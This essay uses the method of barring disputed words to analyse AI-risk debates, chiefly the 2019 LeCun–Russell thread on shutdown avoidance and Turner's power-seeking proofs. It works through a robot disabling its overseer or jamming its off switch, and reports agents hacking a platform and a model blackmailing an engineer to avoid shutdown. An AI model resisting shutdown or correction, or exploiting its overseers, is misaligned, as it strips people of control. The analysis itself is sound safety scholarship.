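# Public debates about AI risk in which fixing the terms removed or sharpened the disagreement

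## How to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about the world

Public debate about AI risk concerns the harm that advanced AI might do, including human extinction. Computer scientists, philosophers and people who work at AI companies disagree sharply about how likely such harm is and what would cause it. They have argued in a 2019 Facebook thread about whether machines will protect themselves, in long chat conversations in 2021 about how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, and on stage at the 2023 Munk debate in Toronto. They have also argued through forecasts, mathematical papers, joint studies and surveys.

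The debaters use the same few terms ("self-preservation", "intelligence", "takeoff", "existential threat") but do not always mean the same things by them. Two people can contradict each other while expecting the same things to happen, or agree on a sentence while expecting quite different futures. It therefore helps to check whether they disagree at all before asking who is right, and philosophers have a fairly good way of doing this.

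### The squirrel and the method of elimination

In the lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), William James describes returning from a walk on a camping trip to find his companions arguing about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man on the far side hurries round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves round just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but does he go round the squirrel? The party was evenly split, and each side wanted James's vote.

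James answered that it depends on what "going round" means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and then north again, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it, to its left, and in front again, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. The campers already agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so watching longer could not have helped either side. Most accepted the distinction, but one or two of the more heated campers called it an evasion and insisted that they meant plain English "round".

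More than a century later, the philosopher David Chalmers gave a definition that fits the campers in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A dispute over a sentence is *verbal* when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly because of that. Many disputes are only partly verbal. Once the parties settle what the word means, they agree about some of what they were disputing and still differ about the rest. A disagreement that survives when everyone attaches the same meaning to every word is *substantive*, which means it is about the world.

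On this definition, whether a dispute is verbal depends on the speakers as well as the sentence they disagree about. Two people who agree that the man went round some animal, but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, can argue over the same sentence that divided James's campers, and their dispute is substantive. Likewise, a dispute over "AI is an existential threat" can be verbal between one pair of speakers and substantive between another, depending on what else they believe.

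People are often bad at saying what they mean by a word, and many words have no tidy definition to find. Chalmers therefore offers a test for which nobody has to define anything, the *method of elimination*:

1. Bar the contested word. To save time, bar its undisputed synonyms as well.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree, and whose truth is part of what they were arguing about.
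3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal (with one exception, to do with very basic words).

Chalmers gives a rough check for "part of" in step 2. The new sentence is part of the dispute if reasonable parties would agree about the old sentence once they agreed that the new one is true, and would also agree about the old one once they agreed that the new one is false. If "planet" is barred from an argument about whether Pluto is a planet, two people who know Pluto's size and orbit will probably have nothing left to disagree about. But if "killed" is barred from an argument about whether Oswald killed Kennedy, the parties will still disagree about who fired the shots. A remaining disagreement does not count if it matters to the original dispute only because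 it bears on how to use the barred word, as when the two people arguing about Pluto go on to disagree about whether astronomers ought to respect tradition.

A sentence that passes this check is close to what people in the AI debate call a *crux*, a claim such that changing your mind about it would also change your mind about the larger question. The term comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California, which taught pairs of opponents to look for a "double crux", a claim that is a crux for both of them rather than just one. A crux may itself contain an ambiguous word, so the dispute may still be partly about words after the opponents find one.

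The test of barring the disputed word has three possible results. If no disagreement remains, it has *dissolved*, and the parties can drop it or, if usage interests them, argue about usage. If they still disagree about a narrower and clearer claim, the disagreement has *sharpened*. If the disagreement moves to another word, they bar that word too and repeat the test.

In 2009 Chalmers gave a talk on the "singularity", the idea that machines more intelligent than people would design machines more intelligent still, and so on. Several listeners objected that nobody knows how to define or measure intelligence. He replied that he did not need the word, only some capacity that he called G. One of the objectors, writing on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), argued that G was as unspecified as the term it replaced, so the difficulty remained.

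That seems a fair reaction to the talk, but Chalmers has since spelled out what G has to do. G must be a capacity for which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. People must be able to build systems with more G than they have themselves, and a large enough rise in G must bring a rise in some other capacity that people care about. For example, G might be programming skill, and the other capacity some specific kind of reasoning. This definition doesn't use the word "intelligence", but people can still disagree about whether the gains would continue. A 10% improvement in one generation of machines might yield only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after, until the process fizzles out. Whether that happens is a question about machines, however "intelligence" is defined. So the spoken exchange seems to have moved the dispute to another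 word, while the later definition gives the two sides a narrower question to disagree about.

The exception in step 3 concerns words so basic that barring them leaves no way to state the disagreement. Chalmers's example, from his slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, is whether a mouse is conscious. Without "conscious", "experience" or "what it is like to be a mouse", two people who agree on every other fact about mice can't say what they disagree about, but they may still disagree. Chalmers calls such concepts bedrock. He thinks there are few bedrock concepts, and that they include consciousness and some moral concepts. "Takeoff" is surely not one, but an argument about whether it would be *bad* for machines to replace people could well come down to a bedrock concept.

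### What the main terms mean

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Some writers use the word more broadly, to mean making AI act on good values no matter who gives the orders. A system that faithfully helps a criminal is aligned only in the narrow sense.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that high intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, someone can accept it and still think that engineers are unlikely to build a highly intelligent machine with a terrible goal.

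*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off unless its designers took special precautions, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom made the more general claim that some intermediate aims serve so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably adopt them. "Tend" and "probably" don't specify how strong the tendency is, so two people who both say they accept instrumental convergence may have very different strengths in mind.

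Bostrom defined an *existential risk* in 2002 as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines it in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but both definitions also cover a permanent world tyranny and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Many speakers and most audiences take the phrase to mean only extinction.

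That last gap is wide enough to produce a purely verbal dispute, and a version of Chalmers's method, the *subscript gambit*, suits it. The debaters replace the disputed word with two terms, one for each party's definition, instead of barring it and looking for substitutes. Suppose one debater says that AI poses an existential risk because she can imagine a government using it to make its rule permanent. Her opponent denies it because he cannot see how AI would kill everybody. Call extinction "existential risk 1" and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, by whatever route, "existential risk 2". If she grants that the first is remote and he grants that the second is a serious worry, they never disagreed. But if he thinks that every tyranny eventually falls, even one with perfect surveillance, they do disagree about whether AI could make a government's rule permanent, which is a more definite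 question than the one they began with and one that history bears on.

### When the choice of word is the real issue

Chalmers acknowledges that fixing the terms does not always end an argument, even between people who agree on all the facts. He would call such a dispute verbal, but not *merely* verbal. Whether the law counts something as murder or marriage can change lives, and in politics a label such as "torture" or "terrorism" affects how people feel about an act even after a philosopher has carefully separated the word's senses.

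David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) go further. They think many arguments about values are *metalinguistic negotiations*, in which each speaker uses a word in their own way and thereby presses for that use. In their example, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. Oscar calls it spicy, and Callie says it is not spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes. They are settling whether to add more spice, because cooks stop adding spice to a dish that everyone calls spicy.

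The dispute over whether waterboarding is torture is an example from politics. One speaker says it is, following the United Nations definition of torture as severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. The other says it isn't, following an earlier practice of the US Justice Department, which reserved the word for pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent loss of an important bodily function. Once the speakers notice that they are using different definitions, they will see that each said something true in their own sense. They still have to decide which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

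"Existential threat" can work in the same way. Two officials might assign identical probabilities to everything AI could do and still argue over whether to call it an existential threat, because the label helps to determine whether a government handles AI like nuclear weapons or like cars. They agree on the facts but disagree about policy. The method of elimination can reveal this if someone checks whether the officials still disagree about what governments should do, but agreeing on how to use the term won't settle that disagreement.

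How much of this is about words is itself disputed. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Teresa Marques argues that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values, and that an account of such disputes needs stronger commitments about value than Plunkett and Sundell supply. That seems plausible for the waterboarding case. Two people could negotiate over a word without having any moral stake in it, and people who share every definition can still want different things done to prisoners. On either view, when people in the AI debate have defined their terms and still disagree, the next step is to check whether they disagree about what to do.

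### Who declares a dispute verbal

Daniel Cohnitz explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020) that if a dispute is correctly diagnosed as "merely verbal", the right response is to declare it over, because the problem the parties thought they had was either not a problem or a smaller one than they believed.

Saying that a dispute is only about words is convenient for anyone who wants to end it. A sceptic about AI risk can say that the fear of self-protecting machines rests on a loose use of "want". Someone who is worried can reply that the sceptic feels safe only because of an odd definition of "intelligence". Either of them may be correct, but each diagnosis favours the person who makes it.

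Any claim that one of these disagreements dissolved or sharpened therefore has to name whoever reached that conclusion. If a participant conceded the point, the record should show which one. If a commentator inferred it, the reader needs to know which side the commentator is on. The strongest evidence is a participant's concession that hurts their own case. The weakest is a commentator's inference that favours their own side, though it can still be right, and a reader can often check it by applying the method of elimination to the transcript. The complaint about G is evidence of the weaker kind, because it comes from an opponent of the singularity argument and Chalmers did not accept it.

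James's squirrel example holds up better, because he had no stake in the dispute and most of the campers who had been arguing agreed with him afterwards. The one or two who held out wanted the ordinary English sense of "round", but that does not show that the dispute was substantive. Chalmers discusses a case of this kind, in which both parties defer to how their community uses the phrase, so one of them may simply be wrong about what it means. He still counts the dispute as verbal, because finding out how English speakers use "go round" would end it.

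## The 2019 Facebook thread on whether machines will protect themselves

On 26 September 2019, Scientific American's blog network published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. LeCun linked to it on his Facebook page, where he and Zador argued in the comments with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks. A reader copied the exchange into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, tidying the layout and correcting some typos.

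The article tries to explain why people fear that machines will take over. In films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*, a sufficiently intelligent computer does whatever it must to survive, including attacking people. LeCun and Zador think this fear confuses intelligence with the instinct to survive, which merely happened to occur together in our own past. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and leave offspring, and natural selection had already given them a survival instinct. They argue that machines never went through natural selection, so they have no such instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Intelligent animals don't always seek power either. Female orangutans, for example, do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over mates. LeCun and Zador worry more about AI weapons, lost jobs and growing inequality.

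The people they were criticising agree with much of this. The idea that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which people worried about AI risk use as a premise. The commenters disagreed about what happens after somebody gives a machine a goal.

A commenter named Elliot Olds was the first to raise the issue of machines protecting themselves. He wrote that a generally intelligent AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market will resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with making money. He added the qualification "unless we do something special to counteract this".

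### Russell's robot and LeCun's five replies

Russell put the same objection mathematically, using a toy *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP is a model that lists the possible situations, the actions an agent can take in each, the probability that an action leads to each new situation, and the rewards. The *optimal* behaviour is whatever gives the highest expected total reward. In Russell's MDP, the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches the person off. The optimal solution, Russell wrote, must include pressing the button, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

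Bengio asked LeCun what he made of this. LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation disappears and you can turn it off.
2. Only somebody "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.
3. Only somebody rather incompetent would leave out a way of adding new terms when the machine misbehaves in an unforeseen way. People already do this to one another through education and laws.
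4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than you, but it can kill you.
5. A second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, will win every time if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The replies differ greatly in strength. The virus example shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee safety, but that is as true of the people as of the machine. The last reply relies on a rule that LeCun states without argument. The rule could favour either side, because if specialists always win, a machine specialised for attack should beat a general-purpose defender.

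### Two senses of "self-preservation"

LeCun also pasted in a passage from *Vanity Fair* that had annoyed him. According to the passage, he had told the BBC that robots would not be built with human drives such as hunger, power, reproduction and self-preservation. Russell had responded that LeCun "keeps saying that there's no reason why machines would have any self-preservation instinct", and that this was "simply and mathematically false". Russell argued that a machine with any goal has a reason to stay in existence, because you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

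Chalmers's subscript gambit helps here by separating two meanings of "self-preservation". Self-preservation 1 is a drive that evolution or an engineer puts into an agent, and self-preservation 2 is the reason to keep going that follows from having an unfinished task. LeCun denied that machines would have the first unless somebody built it in. Russell's argument shows that they would have the second, and he says in the thread that his robot has no built-in survival instinct. So the two agree that the coffee robot lacks an instinct and that it has a reason to avoid shutdown. Russell caused some of the confusion himself, because in the magazine he had used the word "instinct" for something that his mathematics derives from the task.

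LeCun's first reply already uses "self-preservation" in the second sense, because the robot's reason for staying on ends when its job is done, unlike an animal's instinct to stay alive. He then says explicitly that he understands the argument but thinks it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build super-intelligent machines give them moronic objectives. This reply is good evidence that the dispute over "self-preservation" was verbal, because it comes from a participant who is giving up the unqualified claim that machines would have no reason to protect themselves.

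But LeCun fell back into the old usage when he was annoyed, though he had stated the distinction correctly a few comments earlier. Russell complained that arguing against built-in emotions of survival and domination missed his point, since his argument did not need them. LeCun replied that Russell was the one missing the point by "arguing that emotions of survival etc will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior", which Russell had not argued.

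### What "optimal" meant

Zador objected to a different word, questioning whether switching off the human is an "optimal" solution. He argued that a robot that is not all-powerful runs a considerable risk if it kills people, because others may retaliate or may have built well-armed "protector robots" to stop it. An all-powerful robot has endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy.

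Russell answered with sarcasm. Was Zador saying that 2 + 2 is not 4, because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3? He had claimed only that pressing the button was optimal in the MDP as he had defined it, which has no retaliation and no forcefields. (His example also had one person in it. It was Zador who turned this into killing all humans.)

Zador then offered a better analogy. He compared the killer robot to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is a solution but not a natural or likely one. In saying so, he conceded Russell's claim about Russell's own model. Zador was asking whether an actual robot, among people, would find violence worth the trouble.

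Some numbers make the difference plainer. Nobody in the thread gave any, so these are only an illustration. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the person will switch it off before delivery with probability 0.01. If the robot leaves the person alone, it expects 0.99. If it can disable the person at no cost, it is sure to deliver and expects 1. The difference is only 0.01, but an optimal agent takes the larger number, however small the gap. (Pressing the button must cost no time either. Many such models count a delayed reward for less, and a long enough delay would make the robot leave the button alone.)

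Suppose we add either LeCun's safeguard, a penalty of 0.05 for disabling a person, or Zador's retaliation, a 5% chance that others stop the robot before it delivers the coffee. Either one lowers the value of disabling the person to 0.95, so the robot does better to leave the person alone and risk being switched off. But suppose the robot can also jam its own off switch, which would harm and provoke nobody, and the designer forgot to forbid this.

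| What the designer or the world adds | Leave the person alone | Disable the person | Jam the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Russell's model) | 0.99 | 1.00 | not possible |
| Penalty of 0.05 for disabling a person | 0.99 | 0.95 | not possible |
| 5% chance that retaliation stops the robot | 0.99 | 0.95 | not possible |
| Either deterrent, and a free way to jam the switch | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

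The last row is Zador's forcefield, which he offered as a reason not to expect killings. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that stops anyone from ever switching it off. Both are right, because if the robot has many ways to stay on without a penalty, nothing in the model favours the violent one, but all the best solutions leave the person unable to switch the robot off.

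LeCun compared leaving out the safeguard to building cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid. In the example the penalty works, but only within limits. If the robot starts to behave oddly and the person becomes 10% likely to switch it off, leaving her alone is worth 0.90 and disabling her is worth 0.95. A fixed penalty can therefore fail just when she has most reason to switch the robot off. Raising the value of the coffee from 1 to 10, with the original 1% risk, has the same effect, since leaving her alone is then worth 9.90 and disabling her 9.95. Retaliation does not weaken as the stakes rise, but it does weaken as the robot gets better at avoiding it. If the chance of being stopped falls to 0.5%, disabling her is worth 0.995, compared with 0.99 for leaving her alone at the original risk.

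LeCun's first reply also depends on the size of the job. A robot that fetches one cup has no reason to stay on afterwards. Suppose instead that a robot must bring a cup every morning for a year, with a 1% chance each morning that the person switches it off for good. It would deliver about 96 cups on average if it leaves her alone, and 365 if it can disable her on the first day. A penalty of 0.05 makes no practical difference to that comparison, and a single 5% risk of retaliation still leaves an average of 347 cups. Olds's trader, told to make as much money as possible, is in the same position as the robot with the year-long job.

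LeCun also wrote that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives, because otherwise nobody could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans do not dominate others. In Russell's model, the force of a subgoal equals the expected reward it adds. For the single cup this is only 0.01, so a small penalty outweighs it. For the year's supply it is nearly 270 cups. Orangutans are poor evidence either way, since an animal can have no interest in ruling its neighbours and still fight for its life.

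### Why would anyone build it?

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be easy to build a coffee machine without human values, but asked why anyone would. She thought its designers would surely also give it guidelines and priorities, so that it could understand that coffee is not worth a human life. She acknowledged that this *value alignment* was not easy and was still a research problem.

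Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute replied that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that people have strong commercial reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe. Russell answered that we build machines that are not aligned with our values "all the time". Under what he called the standard model of AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume that it is the right one. Social media companies, for example, maximised clicks. Google's photo-labelling system minimised total error, counting every mistake equally, and in 2015 it labelled the software developer Jacky Alciné and his friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Russell wanted machines that are uncertain about their objective and therefore avoid disturbing things whose value to people is unclear, because he saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and installing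 them.

LeCun's answer to this deserved more attention than it got. He pointed out that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without using that objective. For example, engineers train a photo labeller by minimising its error, but it does not look for new ways to reduce error while it labels photos. So "optimising an objective" could describe either how engineers produced a system or what the system does when it runs. Russell's argument depends on a system that searches for ways to reach its objective while it runs. LeCun said that researchers had such systems only in games and simple simulations, which was a fair description of the field in 2019. Russell replied to a similar point that nobody needs to know how a future system will achieve objectives better in order to see that better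 pursuit of a wrong one would be a problem.

### Bengio's summary

Partway through, Bengio summarized both sides. LeCun and Zador held that people would be stupid to build in a drive to dominate. Russell answered that dangerous behaviour can arise without anyone building in such a drive, through imperfect value alignment and subgoals. LeCun and Zador replied that people would be stupid not to program in laws protecting humans. Russell feared that some gap between the machine's values and ours would always remain, and that a powerful enough AI would exploit it, as powerful companies exploit loopholes in the law.

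Bengio thought the debate came down to whether people can handle the misalignment problem. He found it unclear whether they could, but reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that the participants might also disagree because LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk.

If Bengio's guess is right, part of the dispute is about how much risk to accept, rather than about words or machines. If failure meant that everyone died, a 0.1% risk in 2019 came to about 7.7 million expected deaths, and two people who agreed on the risk could still disagree about whether AI's possible benefits justified it. But the 0.1% was Bengio's figure, and neither LeCun nor Zador had given a probability. Zador replied that he agreed with much of the summary, and that value alignment was important and unsolved. LeCun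 replied to other parts of it. So we can't conclude from the thread that LeCun and Zador would accept a 0.1% risk, or that Russell thought the risk was only that large.

Bengio also pointed out that Russell had not fully answered LeCun and Zador's proposal for defensive machines that would stop rogue ones. Russell had said only that he found Zador's version terrifying and that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio inferred that Russell thought such machines might make things worse, because they would carry weapons and could have misaligned values too. LeCun objected that he meant something more like police than soldiers, with jurisdiction over AI systems, not people. Russell did not respond to that.

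Bengio later raised the possibility of AI systems clever enough to foil people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful systems to set the objectives, rather like the discriminator in a GAN. In a GAN, or generative adversarial network, one network produces outputs such as images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who had co-written the paper that introduced GANs, replied that discriminators tend to be biased and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator collapses into producing a single kind of output. That suggests a problem for an AI overseer, because a system that trains against a judge can learn the judge's weaknesses instead of what it was meant to learn. Bengio concluded only that much more research was needed. This dispute would be the easiest in the thread to test by experiment.

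### Facebook as the test case

Both sides used Facebook's own software as their example. LeCun had insisted that objectives must be easy to change when problems appear, and he cited Facebook, his employer, as proof that this happens. The company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also taken steps against clickbait.

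Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had stopped after choosing the wrong objective. He argued that the platform was not super-smart but was super-powerful, because it connected with billions of people for hours a day. LeCun had said that people would have to be "extremely stupid" to put the wrong objective into a super-powerful machine, and Russell concluded that they had done so.

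LeCun's claim was narrower. He had called it unbelievably stupid to give a *super-intelligent* and super-powerful machine open-ended objectives *without safeguard terms*. A wrong objective that somebody can later correct is not a counterexample to that claim, and LeCun called the Facebook story unremarkable, since bad side effects had appeared and the company had taken measures against them.

Both men accept that Facebook's engineers chose objectives that had bad effects and then changed them. The episode shows that capable people make this mistake, which weakens LeCun's suggestion that only fools would. It also shows that they can correct it, at least when the software does nothing to prevent them. It can't show what would happen with a system that has a reason to resist correction, because Facebook's ranking software had no way of resisting. LeCun didn't say how long the harm went on before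 the company acted, and because he worked there, his account of how well the correction went is not neutral.

Russell pressed on how anyone would notice the harm. He thought the side effects of a machine's objective were what economists call *externalities*, costs that a decision-maker's accounts leave out. A government can measure pollution and tax it, but harm is much harder to measure when a system manipulates what people believe and want, so there may be no obvious moment to step in.

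LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard and that there would be mistakes, as when early jetliners lost wings. But he denied that the risk of creating an existential threat by accident was high. Such threats, he wrote, "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since many people consider it an existential or near-existential threat and the people who created fossil-fuel companies did not intend to cause one. LeCun did not reply to that. His claim is also hard to reconcile with his earlier comment that society's occasional failure to control corporations and governments was "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI", because nobody designs those failures.

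All three remarks use the word "existential", but nobody in the thread said what they meant by it. If it means extinction, Russell's example is a doubtful case, which may be why he wrote "near-existential". Bostrom and Ord define the term more broadly to include permanent tyranny, which a tyrant may design on purpose.

### What remained

Towards the end LeCun listed four things on which he and Russell perhaps agreed:

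- People cannot predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objective functions must therefore be open to change.
- People must change them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective by interacting with the machine, much as people educate children, instead of by programming.

He wrote that they perhaps disagreed over the risk of accidentally producing systems that had badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objectives and were powerful enough to be existential threats.

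This is the clearest statement of the disagreement in the thread, and it contains neither "instinct" nor "optimal". It is also more careful than his remark that existential threats have to be deliberate. But by writing "somehow", LeCun skips the problem that Russell's model describes. The coffee robot has a reason to stop a person from switching it off, and it has the same reason to stop her from rewriting its objective, since a robot reprogrammed to make tea would not fetch the coffee either. If that reasoning carries over to real systems, an objective could become hard to modify without anyone intending it. LeCun thought machines would be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can alter a machine's objectives directly. He also wanted part of an autonomous system's objective to be trainable, so that its handlers could teach it to behave, and he later developed this idea into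 a full design.

Bengio wrote the last comment in the archive, which addressed the word "whenever" in LeCun's list. When all the agents were weak humans, he wrote, a badly chosen law or objective did only limited, local harm. As agents become more powerful, they can exploit the misalignment more easily and do more damage, until it could threaten the whole of society, with little time or warning to react. He accepted LeCun's picture of repeated correction but questioned whether the corrections would always come soon enough. Nobody had asked how many of the objectives that designers might plausibly choose would make it optimal to seek power, a question later mathematical work took up.

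### The same positions in 2026

Seven years later, LeCun was still making the same case. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

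That is his 2019 argument about safeguards, and it may correctly explain the cause. But in 2019 he assumed that people who can build very capable machines would not be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. He now says that many leading laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The agents were not super-intelligent and the damage was not existential, so he can still say that engineers are learning from accidents as they did with jetliners. But it has become harder to say that capable systems with poor safeguards belong to a fantasy world.

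Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), began by defining his terms, which the thread never did. When he writes that a system "seeks" or "tries" something, he means that it behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, much as we say that a plant seeks sunlight. He makes no claim about consciousness. He argues that staying in operation helps a system achieve almost any other goal, so it can act to preserve itself without anyone giving it a survival goal. The coffee robot protects itself in this sense. He adds that imitation may reinforce the tendency, because companies train their models on human writing, in which self-preservation is a pervasive theme.

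Russell has since focused his argument on imitation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he told a conference that the field changed its method around 2020 and began producing what are in effect imitation humans, which will probably pick up human objectives such as staying alive. As evidence of a "very strong self-preservation instinct", he cited tests in which a system found compromising emails about the engineer who was going to switch it off, and blackmailed him.

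This third sense of "self-preservation" is closer to the one that LeCun and Zador rejected in 2019. Natural selection shaped the people who wrote the text the machine learned from, though not the machine itself. The blackmail alone cannot show which sense applies, because a system might do it from an imitated drive or because it had an unfinished task. LeCun's earlier remark about the delivered coffee suggests checking what happens when staying on no longer serves the task. A motive that depends on the task should then disappear, while an imitated drive might persist.

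The psychologist Peter Marshall describes two experiments close to this in an essay for The Conversation, which reached Bulgarian readers through Dnes.bg's *Защо някои ИИ отказват да бъдат спрени* ("Why some AIs refuse to be stopped"). In one, resistance to shutdown vanished when researchers told the model that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing its work. In the other, which was much larger, some resistance remained under the same kind of instruction, and nobody yet knows why. The first result fits the view that models resist shutdown in order to finish the task. The second might point to an imitated drive, or to models that follow instructions imperfectly.

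### What a public thread can show

The main advantage of a written thread is that anyone can check the words. LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*, but the word does not appear in the passage he pasted. Russell does say there, rudely, that people had explained the matter to LeCun "in very simple terms". The transcript also shows that Russell dropped LeCun's qualification about safeguards before writing "QED". In a spoken debate, both slips would probably have gone unnoticed.

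Zador admitted that the killer robot is "a solution", and LeCun said he understood the argument, both in their own words and in reply to an opponent. But everyone was writing in public, and the exchange began with LeCun defending himself against an insult, so it is hard to tell what it means when someone left a point unanswered.

Many points went unanswered, because a Facebook thread has no chairman to insist on a reply or close the debate. Bengio did some of this work by asking LeCun to respond to Russell and by summarising both sides, but he was also a participant. Russell did not respond to the distinction between police and soldiers, and LeCun did not respond to the point about climate change. Neither confirmed or corrected Bengio's guess about the 99.9%. LeCun's list of agreed points begins with "perhaps", and in the archived thread Russell never says whether he accepts it.

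## What mathematical definitions of power-seeking settled and left open

In the summer of 2019, Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was trying to prove a version of instrumental convergence. He had not yet found the right definitions when Russell, LeCun, Bengio and Zador began arguing about the same idea on Facebook. He called the debate "really, really confused" when he reviewed their thread about a year and a half later.

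Turner thought the participants had skipped two steps. They should first have specified an environment, as Russell did, but one that represents the real world instead of a toy model. They should then have stated their beliefs about which objectives the machine might have. After that, they could have debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal. Turner added that for some dangers the better question is how probable it is that a machine *learns* to seek power, since training rarely produces optimal behaviour.

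Turner is not a neutral judge, since he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and the remedy he recommended was his own research. But the transcript supports him on one point, that the thread mixed two kinds of reply. Zador's retaliation and forcefields changed the environment in Russell's model, while LeCun's safeguards and Rossi's guidelines changed the objective.

Turner had mocked LeCun's remark about orangutans, but when a reader defended it, he conceded that LeCun was close to a good point, though he had claimed too much. Turner reasoned that some intelligent animals seem not to seek power, so such minds are possible. Since engineers will be trying to build machines of that kind, he asked why we should expect the machines to resemble humans instead.

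### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues presented the definitions and proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which they later rewrote heavily. They cite LeCun and Zador's article for the suspicion that people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines as human. They use a definition of power familiar to philosophers, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

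To measure the power of a situation *s*, draw an objective at random and work out the most reward that an agent could expect to collect from *s* onwards if it acted perfectly. Do this for all the objectives that might come up and take the average. With two adjustments, that average is the power of *s*:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

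Here *R* is the objective, *V\** is the best achievable total reward, and the discount rate γ, a number below 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Subtracting *R(s)* leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. One leads to Off, where it stays forever. The other leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the robot can settle in any of them. An objective gives each place a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The power of Off is 0.5, the average of a single draw. The power of the hallway is 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

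If the robot is patient enough that only its final place matters, it does best to switch itself off when Off has the highest reward of the four places. That is true for a quarter of the objectives, and for the other three quarters it does best to enter the hallway. With 99 rooms, switching off would be best for only one objective in a hundred. A robot that cared only about its next step would compare Off with the hallway itself and choose each for half of the objectives, so the preference for the hallway depends on planning ahead.

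The count does not depend on the even spread of rewards that I assumed for the arithmetic. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. Off gets the 9 in six of them, and the other 18 favour the hallway. This is why Turner and colleagues can say "most" without knowing how objectives are distributed.

The general result has the same form. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most such reassignments. When the agent can't undo its choice, moving to the state with more options also tends to be optimal. For agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, Turner and colleagues prove that avoiding any one given final state is optimal under most objectives. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a final state, so these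 agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, turning left into a ghost leads only to the game-over screen, while turning the other way leaves thousands of outcomes within reach. Most objectives therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

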